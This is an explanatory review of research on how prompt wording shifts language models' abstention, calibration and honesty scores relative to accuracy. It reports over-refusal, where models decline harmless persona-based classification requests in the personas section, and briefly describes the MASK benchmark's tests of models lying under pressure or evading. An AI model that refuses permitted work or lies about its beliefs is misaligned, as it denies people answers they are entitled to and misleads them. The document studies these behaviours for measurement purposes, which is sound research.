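# How prompt wording affects measures of honesty, abstention and calibration in language models, compared with accuracy

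## What is measured and which parts of a prompt can change

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers testing models on factual questions usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Abstention and calibration scores also matter to anyone who relies on the answers. Abstention scores record how often, and on which questions, a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Calibration scores record how well a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. Researchers often treat both as measures of honesty.

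Each of these scores comes from a particular prompt, the text a model receives before it replies. A prompt contains the question, any instructions about how to answer, and often a system prompt, a standing instruction that an operator places before the user's words. Rewriting this text can change the scores, and the question is whether it changes abstention and calibration more than accuracy.

### One question under three prompts

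*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The prompt lists four options, including the correct answer, "Michael Sugeno".

A plain prompt requires the model to pick an option, so the tester learns only whether the answer was right, unless the tester can also read the probabilities the model gave to each option. If the prompt adds "say 'I don't know' if you are unsure", the model can also decline to answer, and the tester can count abstentions. If the prompt instead asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct, the tester can compare the stated probabilities with the results over many questions and compute a calibration score.

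Kumaran and colleagues ran a similar sequence on 1,000 questions with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They collected the confidence ratings in a separate pass, showing each model its own earlier answer, so that asking for a rating could not affect the answer. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions when given the option.

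### Scores for accuracy and abstention

When a model can decline to answer, "accuracy" has more than one meaning. Suppose it gets 100 questions, answers 45 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines the other 40. Its abstention rate is 40 percent and its coverage, the share of questions it answered, is 60 percent. Its overall accuracy is 45 percent, because abstentions count as not correct. Its attempted accuracy, which excludes abstentions, is 45 of 60, or 75 percent. If *c* is overall accuracy and *r* is the abstention rate, attempted accuracy is *c*/(1 − *r*).

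Now the tester forbids "I don't know" and asks the 40 declined questions again. The model gets 10 of them right, so its forced accuracy is 55 percent. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-pass procedure. The model in the example has the same knowledge throughout, but its accuracy is 45, 55 or 75 percent depending on the definition.

Overall accuracy and attempted accuracy can differ widely. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave GPT-5.4-nano 500 logic problems with the possible answers "True" and "False", then added "Unknown" as a third. Overall accuracy fell from 61.9 to 23.2 percent, and the model abstained on 69.4 percent of the problems. Those figures imply that attempted accuracy rose to about 76 percent. Neither measure is enough to tell whether the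 model's ability changed, because overall accuracy falls whenever the model abstains on a problem it would have solved, and attempted accuracy can rise just because the model skips the harder problems.

### Scores for confidence

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways. Verbalized confidence is the probability that the model states, in words or numbers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ask for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, while Kumaran and colleagues offer ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of those probabilities so that long answers do not score lower just because of their length. P(True) combines the two approaches. The tester shows the model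 a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the model assigns to "true". This method comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares any of these confidences with results. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and computes

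$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

where *n* is the number of answers, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, and acc and conf the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error answer by answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where *c_i* is the confidence in answer *i* and *y_i* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better here too.

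AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance would give. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence.

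A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or vice versa. Two models that each give six right answers and four wrong ones are enough to show this.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten answers | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on the six right, 0.85 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since 60 percent of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The other model is badly overconfident about its mistakes. It gives four wrong answers at 0.85, which account for 0.34 of its ECE. Yet a user who discarded every answer below 0.9 would keep exactly the six right ones. This kind of cut-off, below which a model abstains or a user rejects the answer, is called a threshold. The Brier score takes some account of discrimination, but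 the first model still gets a better Brier score even though it cannot discriminate at all.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with simulated answers to 100,000 questions, where a predictor that always outputs 0.5 gets an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Real models can come close to such constant confidence. The small models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gave nearly the same, very high confidence for almost everything. Their AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and any discrimination came from the 3 to 13 percent of replies with confidence below the top value.

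A reworded prompt that lowers a model's stated confidence on every answer, without changing how the answers rank by confidence, will change ECE but not AUROC. A researcher may therefore call the model fragile if they report only ECE, or stable if they report only AUROC.

### Three kinds of prompt change

"Rewording" covers changes that ask quite different things of a model. It helps to sort them by what they do to the task.

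A surface change alters a prompt's wording or layout but not the task or the permitted replies. Xia and colleagues use ten such variants, including "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". Kim and Kang change the layout by moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply.

A format change alters the permitted replies or how the tester asks for confidence. For example, Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option, and Xia and colleagues switched from a probability between 0 and 1 to a list of thirteen phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain".

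A policy change alters when the model ought to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test-makers state a confidence target and a penalty for errors in the prompt. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" earns zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent confident, because the expected score, *p* − 9(1 − *p*), is positive only when *p*, the chance of being right, exceeds 0.9. Pan and colleagues change the policy more loosely, with four system prompts. The mildest tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and the strongest tells it to prefer "UNANSWERED" over the risk of a wrong answer. The prompts also include ten worked examples. None end in "UNANSWERED" in the mildest version, but six do in the strongest, so the strongest prompt demonstrates abstention as well as asking for it.

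The sorting matters because the same change in a score can be a fault or a success. If a surface change to the prompt raises the abstention rate from 10 to 40 percent, that is a defect, because the task gave the model no new reason to behave differently. If the prompt instead adds a heavy penalty for errors, the same rise may be what the tester wanted, and a steady rate would be the defect. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) mentions a training method with this second defect. Its developers reported that models did not learn to behave differently for different targets in the prompt.

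Researchers disagree about format changes. One can argue that a true-or-false question conceals ignorance and that an "Unknown" option lets the model show it. Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option causes models to abstain, even on problems they solve without it. New confidence scales raise a milder version of the problem. In Xia and colleagues' conversion table, "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that would have stated 1.0 cannot do so in words, and its score changes even if its underlying estimate does not.

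Xia and colleagues also measured how much the effect depends on the kind of change. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across prompts that produced equivalent answers. For verbalized confidence, it was 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they varied the request for confidence. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is imperfect because two of the seven confidence requests mainly swap the word "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty", which is closer to a surface change, and because the first score was helped by keeping the confidence request fixed. Confidence on individual questions can also vary far more than these averages suggest. On one question about the element with the symbol Ti, Mistral-123B gave equivalent answers under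 all ten wordings, but stated a confidence of 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five.

Many prompts in the literature make two changes at once. "Say 'I don't know' if you are unsure" adds a permitted reply and an instruction about when to use it. In Kumaran and colleagues' second phase, the models got a fifth option for abstaining, along with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Either or both could have contributed to the abstentions that followed, and comparison with the plain prompt cannot separate their effects.

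### Abstention, safety refusal and honesty

Abstention here means declining to answer because the answer is not known, as when a model declines to name an award winner. In a safety refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model holds back because the answer could cause harm, whether or not it knows the answer. Not all papers separate the two. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, calls both behaviors abstention and groups the reasons for them under three headings: the query (it may be ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), the model's knowledge, and human values. Pan and colleagues confine their measure to factual questions and warn that it may not apply to safety refusals.

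The behaviors may have related causes inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for each of Wen and colleagues' three headings, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can adjust to make a model abstain more or less. The evidence comes from two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A cautious system prompt might increase both kinds of declining, and a grader who counts every "I can't answer that" would then overestimate how well the model recognizes what it doesn't know.

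"Honesty" is similarly ambiguous. In one sense, an honest model admits what it does not know. *BeHonest* (2024) measures this as the share of questions on which a model either correctly answers something it knows or says "I don't know" to something it does not. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) uses much the same sense and sets lying aside, on the assumption that models seldom give a wrong answer when they know the right one, unless a special prompt or special training leads them to. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) widens the definition to self-knowledge plus self-expression, meaning that the model is aware of what it knows and conveys it faithfully.

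In the other sense, an honest model does not lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief and is intended to be accepted as true. They infer the belief from the model's answers to neutral questions, then put the model under pressure to say something else. Accuracy compares the belief with the facts, while honesty compares the statement with the belief, so a model can be honest when its belief is wrong and can lie even when its belief is correct.

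The same reply can pass under one of the two senses of honesty and fail under the other. If a model knows a damaging fact and answers "I'm not sure", Ren and colleagues would record evasion rather than a lie, but the reply would fail the standard of *BeHonest* because the model withheld something it knew. In tests of abstention and calibration, a change of wording is usually a nuisance that might distort the measurement, whereas tests of lying measure how the model's answers differ between the neutral prompt and the one that applies pressure.

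### The views in dispute

Researchers hold, or have supplied evidence for, five views on how wording affects these scores. Ling and colleagues hold that the prompt causes many abstentions, and that models abstain on problems they can solve. Kim and Kang hold that a confidence score depends so much on how the tester elicits it that comparing methods means little without the full prompt. Work such as Kumaran and colleagues' supports a third view, familiar from signal detection theory, that wording mainly changes the threshold for answering and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the prompt should state how errors count, and that models should decide when to abstain on that basis. The fifth view is that measures of honesty are no more sensitive to wording than accuracy is, contrary to what much of this work assumes. The high robustness scores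 that Xia and colleagues found for most methods of estimating confidence are evidence for this view.

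## The view that the prompt itself produces many abstentions

Ling and colleagues use "abstention inflation" to mean the extra abstentions that appear when a prompt offers "Unknown" as a reply. If they are right about the cause, a tester who adds this option to find the limits of a model's knowledge also causes some of the abstentions.

The evidence for this view comes from ten experimental settings. The main ones use three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and two sets of true/false logic problems. FLD contains computer-generated puzzles with nonsense facts, and FOLIO contains problems that people wrote in ordinary English. Each model got 500 problems from each set, half true and half false, and the given facts determine every answer.

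### Adding the option and renaming it

In the baseline setting, the model reasons step by step and then answers "True" or "False". The second setting adds the option "Unknown" ("Uncertain" in FOLIO). With this option, overall accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points, and the models chose it on 34.5 percent of problems. This rate ranged from 38.6 to 69.4 percent on FLD and from 15.4 to 22.2 percent on FOLIO. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 78.4 percent of the FLD problems in the baseline setting and chose "Unknown" on 42.4 percent in the second, so it abstained on at least 20.8 percent of the problems that it had answered correctly without that option, measured as a share of all FLD problems.

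Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth choice to four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic. No model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4 percent of the questions in any set. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast, because the logic questions (from LogiQA, a set based on Chinese civil-service exams) were hard for these models, which got between 50.6 and 73.4 percent of them right.

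Further settings changed details of the true/false prompt while keeping three options.

| Change to the test | Effect on the rate of "Unknown" replies |
|---|---|
| Adding the option to true/false problems | from none to 34.5 percent on average |
| Adding the option to four-option questions | from none to 7.4 percent at most |
| Labeling the three options A, B and C | 6.3 points at most |
| Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" | 6.2 points at most, 2.5 on average |
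| Moving the option to first or second place | 4.1 points at most |
| Raising the sampling temperature (randomness) from 0 to 2 | 7.4 points at most |

In the study, adding a permitted reply, which is a format change, shifted abstention by tens of points, while renaming or moving that reply, which is close to a surface change, shifted it by a few. Synonyms such as "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no detectable difference in any of twelve tests. These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that paraphrasing a prompt easily changes abstention, though readers might take the title's phrase "prompt artifact" to mean that.

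Ling and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the random words. Since "Cerulean" has nothing to do with uncertainty, they argue, the trigger must be the presence of an extra option and not its meaning. The wording of the full prompts weakens this argument. In the baseline prompt, the model must judge whether a hypothesis is "logically true or false given the facts", while in the prompt with the extra option it must judge whether the hypothesis is "logically true, false, or undetermined". The word "undetermined" stayed in the instruction when "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown" as a reply. A model that judged a hypothesis undetermined could therefore have inferred that "Cerulean" was the label for that answer, since it was the only one left. A cleaner test would add "Cerulean" to the list of replies and keep the original true-or-false instruction, but none of the ten settings does this.

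The same difference in wording affects the comparison with four-option questions. For those questions, the instruction stayed the same and only the list of options grew, while the true/false prompt gained both an option and a new task description. The test with letter labels shows that the look of the options doesn't cause the contrast, but it can't separate the effect of adding the option from the effect of the word "undetermined".

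### How many of the declined problems could the models solve?

To find out whether the models could have answered the problems they declined, Ling and colleagues posed each one again and told the model to choose "True" or "False". These answers were right 66.1 percent of the time. Across the six pairings of model and problem set, accuracy ranged from 52.5 percent (GPT-5.4-nano on FLD) to 83.4 percent.

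A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so 66 percent correct doesn't mean that the models knew 66 percent of the answers. Suppose they knew a share *α* and guessed on the rest. Then

$$0.661 = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = 2(0.661) - 1 \approx 0.32$$

On this account, the models could solve about a third of the problems they declined and would have been guessing on the rest. Most of the "Unknown" replies may therefore have been sincere. Ling and colleagues make this correction in an appendix and get shares between roughly 5 and 67 percent for the individual pairings. In the abstract, they write less cautiously that models deny they can answer "even when they can".

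The paper treats 32 percent as a strict lower bound, which seems too confident. The rerun was a follow-up message in the same conversation. Besides removing an option, it told the model to pay more attention and said that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". The model therefore got a second attempt and was told that the facts settled the matter.

The baseline results allow a rough check without that hint. If the new option did not change the models' other answers, all of the 19.8-point loss in accuracy came from the 34.5 percent of problems they declined. They would then have solved about 57 percent of those problems in the baseline (19.8 divided by 34.5). After the same correction for guessing, they would have known the answers to only 15 percent. The assumption may not hold exactly, but across the six pairings the accuracy loss rose closely with the "Unknown" rate,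 by about 5.6 points for every 10-point increase.

The split into "known" and "guessed" is a simplification. A model that was 66 percent sure of its answer to every declined problem would also score 66 percent when forced to choose, yet it would never have declined a problem when it was certain of the answer. Whether it should answer at that level of confidence depends on how bad an error would be, which these prompts never specify. A model that finds no proof may also answer "False" when forced to choose, and it would then be right on every false item without having refuted anything.

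Open questions avoid lucky guesses, since a model is unlikely to hit on the right name or date by chance. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used PopQA, a set of factual questions about often obscure subjects, and asked for a best guess after each "I don't know". Telling GPT-5 mini that it could say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of questions it answered from 97 to 29 percent. The share fell from 99.9 to 70 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and to 0.2 percent for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The published rates imply that GPT-5 mini's best guess was right on about 36 percent of the questions it had declined, and Gemini's on about 32 percent.

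These shares are close to the corrected figure from the logic problems, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. The shares support the claim that a simple permission to abstain makes models withhold many correct answers, although about two thirds of the withheld answers would have been wrong. GPT-5 mini's knowledge seems not to have changed much. It got about 45 percent of all questions right under the plain prompt and about 48 percent when its forced guesses are counted.

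### "Unknown" as a wrong answer

A more basic objection to calling these replies abstentions is that "Unknown" is an official label in both FLD and FOLIO, meaning that the facts neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. A model that picks it for a provable hypothesis may be giving a wrong answer about what the facts prove, much as it would by answering "False", rather than abstaining.

The self-diagnosis results fit this reading better than the one Ling and colleagues prefer. They asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown" and offered two explanations: the problem was too hard and the model gave up, or there was too little information for any answer to be correct. In every pairing, the models chose the second explanation for 94.6 to 100 percent of replies. Ling and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what the models can do and what they report, but a model that took "undetermined"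 literally and reached that verdict by mistake would give the same explanation.

Two worked cases in the study support the same conclusion. In one, GPT-5.4-nano is asked whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts. Without the extra option, it finds a five-step proof. With the option, it reasons that the proof requires "the greenbottle is a thirstiness", finds no fact that states this directly, and concludes that the hypothesis cannot be derived. It misses a chain of facts that implies the greenbottle statement. The reply is wrong because the search stopped early, though the option may have made stopping early more likely.

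The other case concerns Jack, who is either an employee or a wage earner, and "either a human or a phone". The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The official answer is "False" because Jack must be human and so, if "either ... or" excludes both, isn't a phone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say that this reasoning matches the label "False" and that the model abstained only at the last step. But a hypothesis that doesn't follow from the premises can still be true. The model never ruled out that Jack was an iPhone, so "Uncertain" was the right conclusion from its own incomplete argument.

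Some of FOLIO's official labels are also wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a re-annotation that corrected 8.4 percent of them. If some of those problems were undetermined, models that said so were marked wrong for a correct answer. This could matter for FOLIO, where "Unknown" rates were around 20 percent, but it can't explain the much higher rates on FLD.

An independent study, *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), allows a further test of the objection. It distinguishes genuine "Unknown" answers, where the premises leave the matter open, from epistemic ones, where the premises settle it but the model is unsure or inconsistent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 204 FOLIO problems in logical notation, without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt told them to use "Unknown" only if the premises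 left both sides possible, but GPT-5.2 chose it on 41.5 percent of the problems that had a definite answer, and Claude on 72.6 percent.

Huang and colleagues then tried to recover the missing answers. They asked about each hypothesis and its negation, since a model that labels the negation false should label the hypothesis true. Where a model still answered "Unknown", they asked it to reconsider and, if both versions remained unresolved, asked whether the premises entail each statement, yes or no. The procedure lowered the mistaken "Unknown" rate from 41.5 to 36.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 72.6 to 53.3 percent for Claude. Some of the "Unknown" replies were therefore defaults that closer questioning could change. Most did not change, as one would expect if the models had often failed to find the proof. However, the procedure keeps "Unknown" whenever the yes-or-no answers conflict, so it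 may miss some answers that the models could have given.

The option still has a real effect, because a user who reads "Unknown" gets no answer, whatever the model meant. But if many of these replies are mistaken verdicts, the 34.5 percent rate measures errors in three-way logic as well as any inclination to abstain, and the study offers no way to separate the two. The four-option questions come closer to measuring abstention itself, because "Unknown" is never the correct label there, and the effect was small on those questions.

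### Reasoning, internal activity and training

Ling and colleagues also argue that a model works out the answer and then overrides it near the end. In one setting, they gave the written reasoning to a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. The smaller model failed to find the right answer in 34.4 percent of the baseline reasoning and 37.0 percent of the reasoning written with the option present. Accuracy on the same problems fell by 19.8 points, so the option appeared to affect the final answers more than the reasoning.

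The pattern disappears on the problems the models declined. On those problems, the probe read the right answer from 40.6 percent of the reasoning and the opposite answer from 37.4 percent, which is no better than chance between the two. The rest was non-committal. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the rerun.

The internal evidence comes from Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. A technique called the logit lens converts the model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had to answer at that point. Adding the "Unknown" option made that answer more likely relative to the two definite answers, mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, the log-odds of "Unknown" rose by 11.7 in the version trained on example instructions and responses, by 5.4 in the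 base model that had only learned to predict text, and by 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

A late rise is consistent with an override, but a model that follows its prompt would also show one. One version of the prompt offers "UNKNOWN" as an option and says when to choose it, while the baseline never mentions the word. Ling and colleagues infer that a correct answer was present in the middle layers, but they did not read a true or false answer from those layers. The differences between the training stages are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that instruction training makes models more responsive to such an option.

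A comparison of Gemma models at four sizes gives partial support. In the two smallest, instruction training raised both accuracy and the rate of "Unknown" replies. On FLD, that rate rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two largest, instruction training still raised accuracy, but the gap in "Unknown" rates between models with and without it mostly closed. The proposed explanation is that training examples reward "I can't answer" equally for unanswerable problems and hard ones, so a model learns that the reply is acceptable whenever reasoning gets difficult. The models replied "Unknown" more often when proofs were longer, but the rate could exceed 20 percent even for problems of one to three steps.

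The replies were also stable. When Ling and colleagues repeated each declined problem three times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1 percent of them, compared with the 8.2 percent expected if each reply were an independent draw at the model's average rate. This rules out random noise but doesn't distinguish a bias from real uncertainty, since a model that can't find a proof will probably fail to find it again. The choice also depended on the problem, as the models chose "Unknown" 85.1 percent of the time when it was the correct label and 34.5 percent of the time when it wasn't.

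The results for the three commercial models may not describe what a user of GPT-5.4-nano or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite would see. A partner company hosted the models on its own computers, and Ling and colleagues report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

### Other models and other ways to offer the option

Studies of other models also find that an explicit option can matter, but they differ on how much. On small open models, the effect on four-option questions is also weak. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, inserted "I don't know" at a random position among the answers to 1,600 questions, 400 for each of four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The models picked it on 32 questions (2 percent) but switched from one ordinary answer to another on 439 (27 percent). Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent because gains and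 losses nearly canceled out. Inserting an option also changes the letters of the answers after it, which may account for some of the switching. Even so, a steady accuracy score should not be taken as proof that the answers are steady.

The most recent models do not all behave this way. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with the option "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained in 0.2 percent of replies. Two Gemini models abstained in about 6 percent, three Claude models in 36 to 49 percent, and ChatGPT Astra in 63 percent. These figures contradict any general rule that multiple choice is hardly affected. They also cast doubt on the idea, which the Gemma results might suggest,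 that the effect fades as models improve.

Wilcox and colleagues then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which should have made abstention the only right choice. Abstention rose by just 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. The small change could mean that the option to abstain, rather than the state of the evidence, drives abstention. It could also reflect sincere ignorance, since a model that doesn't know an obscure finding can't tell that it is missing from the list. Without a run that removed the option and forced an answer, there is no way to tell how often ChatGPT Astra abstained when it would have answered correctly.

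Results on medical questions are similarly mixed. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that explicit abstention options increased abstention far more than alterations to the input did, which matches the ordering in the logic experiments. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues removed the correct answer and added "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical decision. The models still almost never abstained, so offering the option is evidently not enough to make every model use it.

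How a tester offers the option can also matter. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test in which the correct answer was missing and the instructions allowed eleven models to choose none of the answers. They still gave a false answer between 12 and 97.5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Each model's rate fell between its rates in two other formats, one that listed "none" as an option and one in which several questions shared a pool of answers.

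Even the finding that rewording the option has little effect may not extend beyond these logic problems. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) compares two abstention options for small models that answer questions about images. In fog with a visibility of 7.8 meters, one Qwen model abstained on 85 percent of questions when the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but on 53 percent when it read "I don't know". Another model, Smol-2.2B, abstained on 96 percent of perfectly clear images with the longer option and 48 percent with the shorter one. Two of the other models showed almost no difference. The longer option also gives a reason, so it isn't a pure paraphrase, but a tester might make this kind of change without thinking about it.

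A prompt that leaves out an option for uncertainty isn't a neutral baseline either, because it can also distort models' answers. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) examines questions whose facts don't determine an answer, such as ones that give only part of someone's ranking. Models filled the gap with unstated assumptions, for example by completing the list alphabetically. An explicit option for uncertainty stopped this in some settings but not in others.

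### Personas and forced replies

Prompts can also produce non-answers in the form of false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to classify text from the viewpoint of one of 15 personas, such as "a Black person" or "an able-bodied person". The models rated how offensive or how polite a text was, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. The study used nine prompt versions, which combined three phrasings with three reply formats. The unforced format let the model explain itself, the semi-forced format told the model to give only a label, and the forced format added that it had to pick one of the options.

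Refusal rates varied widely by task and model. The average rate across models was 14.7 percent for offensiveness, 5.6 percent for politeness and 1.4 percent for the sentence task. On offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87.4 percent of requests, while Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Adding a persona increased refusals in most models, including by 17.3 percentage points for Qwen1.5-32B and 14.1 for Llama3-8B. The increase varied with the persona. Models refused 14.7 percent of requests with Black personas and 4.2 percent with able-bodied personas.

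Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank the model as the strongest influence, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt version. The prompt's last place is somewhat misleading because the category combines rephrasing with the reply format and averages over all models. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52 percent of unforced requests but only 17.3 percent across all three formats. If the formats were about equally common in the sample, nearly all of its refusals came from the unforced one, and the same holds for Gemma2-9B. Stricter formats seem to have produced more refusals from the two Llama2 models, whose unforced rates of 61 and 74 percent are below their overall averages of 77 and 87 percent. These opposite effects partly cancel in the average, which makes the prompt look less important than it was for particular models.

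This supports the view that the permitted form of a reply can determine whether a model answers. It is weaker evidence about whether models know the limits of their knowledge. Rating offensiveness is a matter of judgment, and the software that counted refusals searched only for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It counted safety refusals together with statements that context was missing or that an AI has no opinions. The models are also old, and the later Llama and Qwen versions in the study hardly refused at all, although Gemma2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

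## The view that confidence scores depend on how they are elicited

A tester who wants a probability for each answer, not just an "Unknown" for some, can either read it from the answer's token probabilities or ask the model to state it. Earlier studies disagree about which method is better calibrated. Kim and Kang show that the better-calibrated method can change with the prompt in which the tester reads the token probabilities, even when the answers stay the same.

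### One answer read in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short factual questions, which gave 20 pairings of model and question set. A confidence prompt first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The model gave both in one reply, with the guess after "Guess:" and the probability after "Probability:". The guess was then graded right or wrong, and the guess, probability and grade stayed fixed from then on.

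A tester can read the token confidence of an answer without asking the model to write it again. The tester places the stored answer after some other text and records the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn. Kim and Kang did this in three contexts:

- **Bare question:** The user's message contains the question and the label "Answer:". The model's reply begins with the stored answer.
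- **"Answer:" slot:** The user's message contains only the question. The reply begins with "Answer:", followed by the stored answer.
- **"Guess:" slot:** The user's message contains the full confidence prompt. The reply begins with "Guess:", followed by the stored answer. This is where the model originally wrote it.

They then subtracted the token confidence's ECE from the stated confidence's ECE, and did the same for AUROC. The stated confidence and the labels stay fixed, so any change in either gap comes from the token confidence.

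| Average over 20 pairings | Stated | Token, bare question | Token, "Answer:" slot | Token, "Guess:" slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |

The average ECE of token confidence is almost the same after the bare question and in the "Guess:" slot because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Within a pairing, the ECE gap changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its average size after the bare question (0.304). Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 in the "Guess:" slot. It was below accuracy in 18 pairings after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. Higher confidence suits a model that is usually right, so the "Guess:" slot gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 pairings with accuracy above one half, and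 in none of those below.

The AUROC gap changed by 0.189, more than its average size of 0.145, and token AUROC rose in all 20 pairings. AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers, so rescaling the scores can't produce this result. Some right answers must have risen in the ranking to match or pass wrong ones, and the share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order rose from about 57 to 76 percent.

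For the same reason, rescaling doesn't remove the difference. Even when Kim and Kang fitted a separate correction to the token confidence in each context, the Brier score was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 in the "Guess:" slot. In every pairing, a correction fitted in one context also did worse in the other context than a correction fitted in that other context.

Whether stated or token confidence scored better changed between the bare question and the "Guess:" slot in 8 of the 20 pairings under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only reversals where the 95 percent intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. By AUROC, stated confidence usually scored better after the bare question, while token confidence usually did in the "Guess:" slot. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as big.

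### Which part of the prompt matters

The "Guess:" slot differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts of the confidence prompt one at a time. They combined four versions of the user's message with each of the two labels and read the same answers in all eight combinations.

| User's message | Token AUROC after "Answer:" | Token AUROC after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
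| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Telling the model to give only a short guess changed AUROC the most. Asking for a probability left AUROC almost unchanged after "Guess:" and lowered it by 0.033 after "Answer:". Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply, a change in layout, lowered AUROC by only 0.019. As in the abstention experiments, the layout of the prompt mattered much less than the form of reply it asked for.

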